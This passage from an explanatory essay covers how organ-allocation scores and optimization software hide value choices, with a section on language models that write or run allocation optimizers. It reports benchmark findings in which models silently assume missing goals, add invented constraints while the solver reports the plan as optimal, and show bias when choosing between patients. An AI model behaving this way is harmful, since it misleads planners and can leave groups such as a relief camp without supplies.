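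The score applies only to livers from brain-dead donors, while doctors at the nearest center decide who gets a liver from a donor whose heart stopped. Brain-dead donors provided about three-quarters of the livers transplanted from deceased donors in the scheme's first ninety months, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Of the livers it offers to adults on the ordinary list, the scheme randomly selects about one in ten for patients with rarer conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. This works like the reserved vaccine doses and protects people whom a survival prediction might never put first.

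### Why patients with cancer rarely came first

The score made a stranger error in predicting that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. A longer life without a transplant means less benefit from one, so cancer lowered a patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers allocated by the score.

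The designers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable alone, and the absurdity appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both. The essay compares this to a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

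NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. Harrison and other critics then took the argument to The Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). Raj and colleagues replied in defense of the score. According to a reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they said that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

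The risk of the cancer returning could justify making some patients wait. But that risk affects survival after a transplant, so it should lower predicted survival with a transplant instead of raising predicted survival without one. A patient who asked why they had been passed over would have been given the wrong reason, even if the decision was right.

Other changes to the ranking attracted less attention. In September 2019, an NHS Blood and Transplant update to its kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered which patients appeared in the ranking. Staff removed it after eight days. In May 2023, they stopped the score from counting whether a patient was already in the hospital.

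### Whether fewer people died

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. Before the launch, they tested three rules on patients whose data had not been used to build the models. The rules ranked patients by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival with one, or by the difference between the two. They chose the difference after comparing deaths on the list and total years of life under each rule.

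In 2018, however, patients got a new score and, at the same time, began competing nationally instead of within regions. A national list could have saved lives under the old score too, by letting livers travel to places with more very sick patients, so comparing deaths before and after the launch cannot separate the two effects.

Later results are also less impressive. In its latest monitoring report, from October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant tracked the share of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Before the scheme, the share was 10 to 11 percent. Since then it has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, so at least one year was worse than any in the comparison period. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme probably prevented deaths at first, but these figures do not establish a lasting improvement or show whether the people saved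 were the ones the public would have chosen.

### Asking the public to choose a goal

NHS Blood and Transplant later began a review of the scheme, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, helped it collect the views of patients and families. The trust explained three possible goals. Need puts the sickest patients first. Utility favors those who would live longest after a transplant. Benefit favors those who would gain the most days of life from it.

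Over a whole lifetime, Tom ranks first by need, while Maya ranks first by both utility and benefit. With the five-year cap, Tom ranks first by benefit, and the two tie on utility because each gets 4.5 years. Someone who told the review they supported benefit, with people like Maya in mind, would therefore have endorsed a score that puts Tom first. The trust mentioned that the score covers the next five years, but it left age out of its arguments for and against each goal.

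The trust also explained that the score ignores how long most patients have waited because research shows that counting waiting time does not advance any of the three goals. That is true only because fairness to people who have waited a long time is not one of the goals. The trust expected a final report by summer 2025, with recommendations for senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant.

### How the US lung score adds up

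The United States ranks lung patients with a score that makes more of the choices behind it visible. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the rules, introduced the score in March 2023, after its lung committee used simulations to help set the weights. Each patient can earn up to 100 points. The table gives the original and current weights, taken from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

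| Component | Points from 2023 | Points from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

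This score also stops counting five years after a transplant. It limits the effect on children by giving them up to 20 points for their age, but a 19-year-old gets none of these points.

Blood type earns points because it limits which lungs a patient can receive. People with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors. People with type A can accept lungs from A or O donors, and people with type AB can accept any. Under the previous rules, type O lungs generally went to type O patients first. The new score removed that priority, and the points were meant to make up for it.

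The weight for blood type was 5, but no patient could earn anywhere near that. The score converted *p*, the share of donors a patient cannot use, into a rating of

(100^*p* − 1)/99.

For type O, *p* is 0.5 and the rating is about 0.09, so type O patients received 9 percent of the five points, or 0.455. The committee used the same steep curve for blood type, height and antibodies to reserve most of the points for patients who can use almost no donors. No blood type rules out more than half of donors, so most of the five points were unattainable. When a type O patient and a type A patient competed for type O lungs, the type O patient had an advantage of 0.41 points out of 100, which a slightly shorter flight to the type A patient's hospital could cancel.

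### A simulation that ignored blood types

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because a 2021 simulation predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under every version of the score, and the committee did not want to give them too much priority. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains that the simulation allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the extra transplants it predicted for type O patients would have been impossible in practice.

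The software that allocated real lungs did check blood types, so nobody received lungs of an incompatible blood type. But in the score's first three months, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the previous three months, while total transplants rose from about 670 to about 780. Patients with other blood types therefore received more. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list but received only 35 percent of the transplants, and they were sicker than other patients when they received them.

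The network changed the blood type curve on September 27, 2023, after two weeks of public comment instead of the usual minimum of 45 days. Type O patients received all five points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30. Type O's advantage over type A grew from 0.41 points to 4.7, although the official weight for blood type was still 5.

In the three months after the blood type rating was modified, type O patients received 11.6 percent more lung transplants, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. The median distance between donor and transplant hospital rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) followed patients for longer and adjusted for how sick they were. It found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 percent but was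 still only about half the rate for type A patients.

They also estimated what would have happened if the network had used the corrected curve from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Between March and September 2023, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, type A patients 48 fewer and type B patients about 10 fewer. The number of deaths on the waiting list would have been the same, roughly 105, with four to five fewer among type O patients and about five more among types A and B. On these estimates, the correction made the risk of dying less dependent on blood type, which was what the committee had wanted the points to do.

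The network corrected this mistake within seven months of launching the score, whereas the UK liver score still counted only five years of benefit a decade after the patient group's warning. One reason is that the simulation contained an error that everyone could recognize. Counting its transplants between incompatible blood types would have exposed the error before the launch, and real transplant numbers exposed it soon afterwards. The liver software calculated five-year benefit as its designers intended, so no test of the code could have found the problem, and records of patient outcomes could not settle whether five years was the right period to count.

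### Five more points for nearby patients

On November 20, 2025, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency in lung allocation from 10 to 15 (OPTN, 2025). The change favors patients at hospitals near the donor. HRSA had found that, since 2023, lungs had more often gone to someone other than the next patient in line, and the board hoped that a shorter, more local list would be easier to follow. It used an emergency procedure that let it act before consulting the public.

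Three days earlier, the lung committee had voted 12 to 0 to recommend no change. Offers out of sequence were already falling, and members wanted more time to see why. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting, and anyone who saw only this second vote could easily mistake it for approval. Nine members picked a weight of 15 percent with a steeper penalty for distances between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, and three abstained, according to the committee's OPTN (2025) summary.

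In the committee's simulations, the option shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error, and children and the shortest adults received slightly fewer transplants. An official from the national transplant registry warned that short patients, who are disproportionately women, already have trouble getting lungs, and that also having type O blood multiplies the disadvantage.

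The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, campaigned against the change. In *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*, it told patients that the board had taken the points from categories such as height, antibodies and blood type. Those three categories lost only 0.8 of the five points. The board reduced every other component by the same proportion, so the two survival components lost 2.8 points and the priority for children and past donors lost 1.4.

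The larger effect comes from moving the points to efficiency. Suppose a patient near the donor earns all the efficiency points and a distant patient earns 40 percent of them. Under the old weights, this gives the nearby patient a 6-point advantage. If the distant patient is ahead by 7 points on everything else, perhaps because she is sicker, she gets the lungs. Under the new weights, her lead shrinks to 6.6 points and the nearby patient's advantage grows to 9, so the nearby patient gets them. One patient wrote to HRSA that her height of five feet, her type O blood and her listing at a rural center now all put her at a disadvantage.

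The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that the network had not supplied rigorous evidence that a problem existed or that the change would fix it. HRSA itself expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence offers but not eliminate them. Anyone could read and dispute the new weights, unlike the cap on the liver score or the error in the lung simulation. Critics could argue about the change's drawbacks and whether shorter journeys justified them, but they got an official chance to do so only after the board had voted.

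The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment from May 20 to July 3 (OPTN, 2026). Under the November resolution, the change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. In June, a board member asked for public data on out-of-sequence offers for each organ, which would help people judge the change, but HRSA was still developing the data (OPTN, 2026, June meeting summary).

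A year may be too short to find out whether the change increases deaths. Lyden and colleagues compared two periods of about six and a half months, in which 92 and 97 patients died or became too sick for a transplant. An increase of 10 percent would add nine or ten patients, which is about as much as such counts vary by chance. The registry official also warned the committee that patients who wait longer may survive to get their lungs but be much sicker by then, and a count of deaths on the waiting list would not include them.

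## What changes when AI models do the planning?

Until recently, anyone who wanted an optimizer usually needed a specialist to write one. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 81 percent of commercial users had advanced degrees in a 2023 survey by Gurobi, which sells leading optimization software. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of that work from a request in ordinary English. They can write a new optimizer, explain or rerun an existing one, or decide how to divide the goods without an optimizer.

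### What "efficiently" leaves open

Suppose a relief worker has 600 hygiene kits and asks a language model to "distribute these supplies efficiently" among three camps. Camp A needs 400 kits, and Camps B and C need 300 each. Delivering a kit costs $1 in A, $2 in B and $4 in C.

| What "efficiently" could mean | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Delivery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every kit at the lowest cost | 400 | 200 | 0 | $800 |
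| Meet the same share of need in each camp | 240 | 180 | 180 | $1,320 |
| Prevent the most illness, if the risk is highest in C and lowest in A | 0 | 300 | 300 | $1,800 |

If the language model minimized cost but left out any delivery requirement, the optimizer would ship nothing, and the worker would notice at once. The $800 plan gives Camp C nothing, but it is much harder to question because it uses every kit, costs the least and fits the request as worded. The request leaves open whether each camp should get a minimum and whether the worker could keep some kits for next week.

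### How a language model writes an optimizer

In OptiMUS, a research system from 2024, a language model first picks out the numbers in the request, such as each camp's need, and gives each one a symbol. It then writes the objective and every constraint as a sentence and turns each sentence into mathematics. It also defines the decision variables, which here are the numbers of kits sent to each camp. Finally, it writes code for each piece and joins the pieces into a program that Gurobi's solver can run.

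OptiMUS also checks its own work by prompting the language model with questions, such as whether both sides of a constraint use the same units. It can also have the language model rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and request help from the user or a stronger model if the rating is below 5. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues turned off these requests for help in their main tests. They also assumed that the user's description contained everything needed to build the optimizer, and left vague descriptions to future research.

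Language models have improved since then. With OpenAI's o1, OptiMUS solved 46 percent of IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems. *OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made those problems harder by scattering the information across business documents and data files. The best of the 20 language models it tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, still built 72 percent of the optimizers correctly.

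Many of the failures looked like successes because the program ran and returned an answer. When the language models had to revise an existing program, 19 percent of their submissions ran but gave the wrong value. One building task was to calculate how many fighter pilots a two-year program could train. Gemini 3.1 Pro added a made-up goal involving combat jets and got 25 instead of 125, and the solver reported the plan as optimal. About 29 percent of the 28 optimizers that Gemini 3.1 Pro built incorrectly contained invented constraints. In an allocation program, an invented constraint could exclude a camp without anyone having decided to do so.

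*OR-Space* counts an optimizer as correct if its objective value is within 1 percent of a reference answer. This test catches the pilot error but does not check who gets what. If camps B and C cost the same to reach, sending the last 200 kits to either would produce the same total cost, so the benchmark would accept both plans.

### Whether any benchmark checks for the missing choice

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, come closest to testing whether a language model notices what a request leaves out. They removed 178 facts from 100 complete problems, such as the objective or whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The model could question a simulated user, who knew the missing facts but revealed them only when asked.

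When each question came with suggested answers, Anthropic's Opus-4.8 recovered all the important facts in 58 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 51 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 45 percent and GLM-5.1 in 43 percent. The language models also made between 0.46 and 0.71 "silent assumptions" per run, treating a missing fact as settled without checking it. A method that kept a list of open questions raised DeepSeek's success rate to 68 percent, but it asked about ten questions per problem instead of two or three, and a relief worker in a hurry might not answer them all.

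The benchmark can test whether a language model asks about a guaranteed minimum for Camp C if the original problem had one. If the original problem only minimized cost, there is no minimum to recover, so asking who should go short would earn no credit and would add to the count of questions. *OR-Space* and the OptiMUS tests do not check for this either.

Automated checkers can have the same gap. *OptArgus* (2026) uses language models to find errors in generated optimizers. Its instructions are to compare the objective with the user's text and to treat unusual objectives as valid "if the text literally states them". The checker could catch a program that maximized cost by mistake, but these instructions give it no basis for flagging a cheap plan that leaves out a camp.

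*Ambig-DS* (2026) measured how often language models fill such gaps without saying so, by giving data-science agents prediction tasks that left out how the results would be scored. GPT-5.4 silently chose a default every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 30 percent of the time. These tasks did not involve dividing goods, but the word "efficiently" leaves a similar gap. An agency could test for silent choices by giving the request about the kits to several language models and counting how many ask about Camp C before returning a plan.

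### Asking an existing optimizer "what if?"

Microsoft's OptiGuide leaves the company's optimizer in place and lets planners ask what-if questions about its plans. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes its use in deciding where to deploy servers for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A language model translates each question into a change to the solver's input, though it can misunderstand what the planner meant. The solver then calculates a new plan, and the language model explains the result.

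Suppose the relief worker starts with the $800 plan and asks what it would cost to give every camp at least 100 kits. The language model adds that constraint, and the solver returns a $1,000 plan with 400 kits for A, 100 for B and 100 for C. "It would cost $200 more" is a correct answer, but it omits that all of C's kits come from B, whose supply falls by half.

The worker could also use the same tool to find out which camp would lose kits. But the sample questions in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) are mostly about cost and whether a company can still meet demand. One is how much more it would cost if a retailer could use products from only one factory. Planners who learn from such examples may never ask who would get less.

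The survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) reports that OptiGuide's accuracy in Azure was above 90 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that models' skill at building optimizers correlated only weakly with their skill at explaining them (0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro revised 69 percent of the programs correctly but scored 32 out of 100 for its explanations, while GPT-5.4 had the best explanation score, at 87. An organization that wants to use a language model for both jobs should therefore test it on each one separately.

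### AI agents running a supply chain

An AI agent can also make the decisions itself. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. They pay for surplus stock and late orders, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

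With language models in all four roles, the best setup cut costs by up to 80 percent compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students. But results varied widely over 30 runs of 25 weeks each with the same instructions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in its worst run, while Qwen-3 4B's averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847.

In repeated runs with identical customer demand, Qwen's orders varied little at the retailer but much more at the distributor and the factory. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not fix this. Limiting each agent's spending helped, and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 percent. But if hospitals were competing for stock, the same limit would restrict those with the least money, whatever their patients needed.

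The wording of instructions mattered most for older language models. Telling GPT-4o mini to minimize "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs cut its costs by 44 percent, but the same change made almost no difference to more advanced models.

The Beer Game has only one retailer, so it cannot show who would go short when several customers compete for stock. But if an agent's orders vary this much between identical runs, chance differences in the language model's output could cause a clinic to run out one week, and investigators might find no priority that explains the shortage.

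### Kidneys, treatment slots and aid money

In other experiments, language models choose between people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and repeated the set 60 times. These models are now old. Like most people, they generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. When only the number of dependents differed, GPT-4o preferred the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

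Answers also varied far more between people than within a single language model. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent for the language models. The language models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option, whereas the Seattle dialysis committee had considered drawing straws. Rewording the coin-flip option as "I need more information" made little difference overall.

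Any published rule treats identical patients alike, so consistency is not a fault in itself. But if many hospitals used the same language model, its tendencies could act like a national policy that nobody had adopted, and the same kind of patient would lose out at all of them.

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested newer language models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. They asked each model how strongly it would prioritize two patients and instructed it to focus on clinical factors. Person A had an 85 percent chance of successful treatment, and Person B had an 82.5 or 78.75 percent chance. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 years of healthy life, so A's expected benefit was at most 1.25 years greater than B's.

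The researchers then added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds and asked again, running each combination of conditions 20 times. All four language models shifted towards Person B if B was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background. The patients' sex had no meaningful effect. Calling B "disadvantaged" and A "privileged" often increased the shift, and with such loaded wording GPT-5-mini put B ahead in nearly every run. When the patients' expected benefit differed by five years, the added sentence no longer mattered.

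The instructions had not asked for a tie-breaker, though many people would accept caring for others as one when two patients' prospects are this close. In half of the 32 combinations of language model and background, the shift also changed measurably depending on whether the model could see its earlier answer. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 tended to move further towards B when they could see it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually did the opposite. A software engineer could therefore change who got the last treatment slot by choosing whether to keep the conversation history.

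Adding agents may not solve such problems. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) notes that in earlier tests, language models made different triage decisions for patients who differed only in traits such as nationality or religion. It describes a simulated disaster in which several agents share each decision about a hospital bed and another agent audits them. If the auditor can review only a few cases, the bias may remain even though the process seems safer.

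*FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests language models for bias in allocating aid money by having them rate requests, rank them or split $10,000 among them. Some prompts define priority by who would benefit most, and others by who is "most deserving of support". Rewording the prompts changed the size of the measured biases more than it changed which models were the most biased. An agency could use the benchmark to help choose a model, but it would have to measure the bias under its own wording. The rating and ranking prompts tell the model to return only numbers "with no explanation or reasoning", so a rejected applicant would have no stated reason to dispute.

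Language models may favor the largest total benefit when they are given no fairness rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models assign work to a simulated community and found that many strongly favored efficiency over equality. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stating a fairness rule did not reliably help older models, which were better at maximizing the total than at meeting the stated rule. An agency that wants a max-min plan would be safer writing that rule into an optimizer than asking a language model to be fair.

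### Easier questions and unreviewed formulas

An attempt to optimize school start times in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded. The best evidence that language models can help people question a plan comes from a later study of start times in San Francisco, *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026). In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, one language model ran an optimizer and another played a principal, a parent or an official. The conversations reached the best schedule for the person being played 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange.

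Real people may be less patient or clear than simulated ones. Each simulated conversation also served only one person. If a principal gets a later start by talking to the optimizer, another school that has no one in the conversation may have to take the 7:50 slot so that there are enough buses.

Language models can also add knowledge that a formula lacks. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), a language model uses experts' spoken advice on factors such as terrain to change an optimizer's plan, while keeping a mathematical guarantee on the plan's performance. An official who knows which road floods could correct the plan without writing an equation.

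But the same convenience can produce far more formulas than anyone can review. If 40 field officers each ask for a new optimizer once a week, their agency will use about 2,000 formulas a year. Two officers could describe the same shortage differently and end up sending the kits to different camps. Leaving something out of a formula also does more damage when a capable solver exploits the omission.

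*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid leaving the ethical choice to the language model. Health workers describe whom they want to prioritize, and the language model writes several possible objectives. A separate program compares how these would affect different groups and picks one, using a fairness rule the user has selected. In the paper's experiments, this produced more balanced results than leaving the whole choice to a language model. Someone still has to select the rule, but it is in one place where others can find it.

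*AllotNet* (2026) argues that aid agencies cannot avoid such software because no manual method could set priorities at the scale they face. The United Nations' humanitarian plan for 2026 counts 239 million people in need, and its most tightly prioritized version covers only 87 million. *AllotNet* proposes a small, readable program that reflects the judgments of many cultures. So far the researchers have tested it on an artificial population whose preferences they chose in advance. These tests can show whether the program recovers known preferences, but not what real people want.

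The need for software at that scale also doesn't justify letting a language model choose the objective. COVAX planned vaccine shares for whole countries with a rule that fits in one sentence. There is a stronger case for using language models to question an objective that an agency has already approved, because a planner who asks "what if?" can compare the answer with a known plan. If each request produces a new formula, an officer has no such baseline and may not realize that the formula for "efficiently" left Camp C with nothing.

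## How can the hidden choices be computed and shown?

Anyone who can run an optimizer can also find out whom it leaves short, usually by changing one thing and running it again. The vaccine agency's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The agency has 120 delivery hours, and 100 people in the city and 100 in the village need a dose. Each city dose takes one hour to deliver and each village dose takes two. The plan that delivers the most doses sends 100 to the city and 10 to the village.

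### What one more guaranteed dose costs

Suppose the agency guarantees the village at least *m* doses and maximizes the total. A guarantee of 10 or fewer costs nothing, because the village gets 10 anyway. Above 10, the guarantee binds, meaning that the program would deliver less to the village without it. The village then gets exactly *m* doses, which take 2*m* hours, and the city gets the other 120 − 2*m*. The total is

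(120 − 2*m*) + *m* = 120 − *m*,

so each further guaranteed dose lowers the total by one. This is the guarantee's shadow price: how much the best achievable objective changes when somebody loosens a constraint by one unit. Software that solves linear problems works out these prices along the way, so they cost the agency nothing extra.

A shadow price is a net figure. Guaranteeing the village one more dose takes two from the city, so an official told only that the guarantee reduces the total delivered by one dose would not know that two people in the city lose theirs.

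Delivery hours have a shadow price too, and it depends on the guarantee. Without one, an extra hour delivers half a dose in the village. With a guarantee of 30, the city gets only 60 doses, so an extra hour delivers a whole dose there. The guarantee therefore doubles what an extra hour delivers and shifts the benefit from the village to the city, which matters to a donor deciding how much to give. Above 160 hours, the city has all it needs, and each further hour again delivers half a dose in the village.

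### Why whole boxes have no single price

Now suppose the doses come in boxes of 20 that the agency cannot split. A box takes 20 hours to deliver in the city and 40 in the village. The agency can send five boxes to the city, or four to the city and one to the village. Both plans deliver 100 doses.

Guaranteeing the village any number of doses up to 20 therefore does not reduce the total. Raising the guarantee from 20 to 21 forces the agency to send a second box, which gives the village 20 more doses but takes 40 from the city, so the total falls by 20. Raising the guarantee from 21 to 40 does not reduce the total further, because the second box already covers it.

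The software may still report a shadow price, calculated as if boxes could be split, of one dose lost for each dose guaranteed. That rate is right on average as the guarantee rises from 20 to 40 doses, but wrong for each one-dose increase. Similarly, 19 extra hours achieve nothing, but a twentieth lets the agency deliver another whole box.

Many real decisions come in whole numbers, such as whether to open a clinic or send a truck, so it is safer to change the constraint by a realistic amount, solve the problem again and report the difference. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2024) describes using an optimizer this way for transplants. A committee could loosen a limit on unequal access and see how many fewer patients, if any, died on the waiting list. The program usually found each answer in seconds, so a committee could test such changes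 during a meeting.

### Plotting the choices

If the agency solves its problem with guarantees of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 village doses, the six plans deliver totals of 110, 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 doses. The plans form a straight line on a graph of village doses against total doses. This line is the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. A plan with 70 city doses and 20 village doses lies below the line, since the agency could deliver ten more city doses without taking any from the village. Varying the weight on village doses would not trace the line, because the plan jumps from one end to the other when the weight passes 2.

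The frontier depends on which goals the analyst plots. If the agency replaces village doses with doses for the worst-off place, the frontier ends at the plan that gives each place 40 doses. Past that point the city becomes the worst-off place and both measures fall, so the plan that gives the village 60 doses and the city none is no longer on the frontier. Someone who saw only the finished graph would not know that this plan had been a candidate.

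A planner can set priorities before or after seeing the options. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, draws a related distinction between searches that use priorities to look for one plan and searches that map the options without them. She argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal results, so the choice between them depends on other values, including computing time and how closely the result matches what the decision-maker wants. Seeing the plans first has a practical advantage for the agency, because a board that had settled on an alpha of 0.25 would discover that it changes nothing. But once people know which plan favors them, they may argue for the principle that leads to it.

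A party would refuse some of the plans on a frontier. Suppose the city and the village each had 60 hours before pooling, enough for 60 doses in the city and 30 in the village. The largest-total plan takes 40 of the village's hours, so the village would do better to leave. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) finds the same problem when regions pool organs. Treating all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions would be better off alone. Okada's method searches for plans that leave no region noticeably worse off than before. Such plans can exist because pooling wastes fewer organs, which creates a gain to share. Pooling delivery hours creates no gain in the vaccine example, so the only plan neither place would refuse is 60 doses for the city and 30 for the village.

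### The tradeoff curves behind the US lung score

The weights in the US lung score came partly from curves of this kind. The researchers, most of them at MIT or the organization that ran the transplant network, started with the official simulator, which could replay two years of lung allocation, with 6,546 patients and 3,326 lungs, under any weights they chose. But it was too slow to test every combination.

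They therefore drew 10,000 random sets of weights, simulated each resulting policy 20 times and recorded 47 outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list, travel distances and gaps in access between groups. They trained simple models to predict each outcome from the weights. The predictions accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variation in simulated outcomes for policies held back for testing. An optimizer could then use these models in place of the simulator to search for weights.

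To draw the main curve, Papalexopoulos and colleagues set a limit on the median distance an organ traveled, found the weights that led to the fewest deaths, then repeated the search with different limits. Each plan also had to give children 20 percent of the points, weight the two survival components equally and avoid widening existing gaps between blood types or height groups.

In the simulation, deaths fell as lungs traveled farther, but the gains shrank noticeably beyond a median distance of about 175 nautical miles, where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10 percent. At that weight, there were about 20 percent fewer deaths than under the old rules, or 118 fewer over two years. The national transplant registry ran its own simulations on more recent patients and estimated a reduction of about 40 percent. The lung committee chose a weight of 10 percent.

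A second curve showed, for each weight on being under 18, the lowest transplant rate that children could end up with, whatever the other weights were. A weight of about 10 percent kept young children's access at its existing level, and the rate leveled off once the weight reached 15 to 20 percent. The committee chose 20 percent instead of the 30 percent that an earlier informal analysis had suggested, which left ten more percentage points for the other factors.

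Without such curves, committees had worked by trial and error. Developing the US kidney rules took a decade and simulations of well over 30 options. Several of the same researchers have since studied kidney allocation in Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*.

The bend in the main curve helped the committee agree but did not settle the question on its own. Deaths kept falling beyond the bend, though more slowly, so stopping there meant deciding that saving more lives did not justify the extra travel. When the network's board raised the weight to 15 percent in 2025, it chose a point with shorter journeys.

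The actual median distance was also about twice the distance on the curve, which was based on patients and donors from 2009 to 2011. In the first three months of the new score, the median rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. The number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 52 to 30, as the committee had expected from the simulations. But the number of transplants also rose, so the new ranking may not explain the whole drop.

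The blood-type requirement illustrates a more serious weakness. Because the model handles blood types incorrectly, a plan could meet the requirement in the model and still harm type O patients in practice.

People also change their behavior when the rules change. The simulator assumed that doctors would keep accepting and declining organs as before. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that hospitals, clinicians and patients respond strategically to new policies. If so, predictions would be less reliable the more a policy differs from the existing one.

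Outsiders had little chance of finding such problems. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, note that the official simulator dates from 2015 and is a black box to the public. They built a faster replacement, with separate parts for each rule, that other researchers can run. They modeled 2017 to 2019, before the current score began, so the new simulator's accuracy under that score has not yet been tested.

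### Who gains and who loses

A frontier plots totals and averages, so it may not show that a group loses heavily. An incidence table lists what each affected group gets under each plan. Suppose 20 of the city's 100 people and 60 of the village's 100 people are aged 60 or older, and each place hands out its doses without regard to age.

| Group | Number in need | Largest total | Proportional fairness | Max-min |
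|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, under 60 | 80 | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| City, 60 and over | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Village, under 60 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Village, 60 and over | 60 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| **Everyone 60 and over** | **80** | **26** | **30** | **32** |
| **Everyone under 60** | **120** | **84** | **60** | **48** |

Under the largest-total plan, 70 percent of younger people get a dose but only about a third of older people do, although nobody entered an age into the program. Switching to proportional fairness gives younger people 24 fewer doses and older people four more. If the disease mainly kills older people, the agency might accept that trade even though the total falls by 20. A table that listed only the city and the village would not have shown this trade.

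*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* makes this kind of comparison. It reconstructs the country's allocation from 2006 to 2017, using a registry of 19,517 transplants. The researchers checked that the simulation resembled what had happened, then reran it without the European Senior Program, which matches older donors' kidneys with older patients. In the rerun, waiting times became less unequal for younger adults and transplants survived slightly longer overall. Older patients found it harder to get a kidney, a loss that the overall survival figure alone would not show.

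The lung committee also had a table like this. The registry's simulation predicted considerably more transplants for children, especially those aged 12 to 17, slightly more for adults under 50, and fewer for patients 65 and over. It also predicted higher transplant rates for Latino patients and lower rates for white patients.

Whoever draws up the table decides which groups to include. Champion describes research on "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair to one group because it puts another at a disadvantage. A disadvantage to short patients with type O blood, for instance, would be hard to spot in a table with separate rows for height and blood type. Adding rows for every combination soon produces groups too small to measure reliably. A practical compromise is to include the combinations that patients or staff have already raised concerns about.

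### Plans that are almost as good

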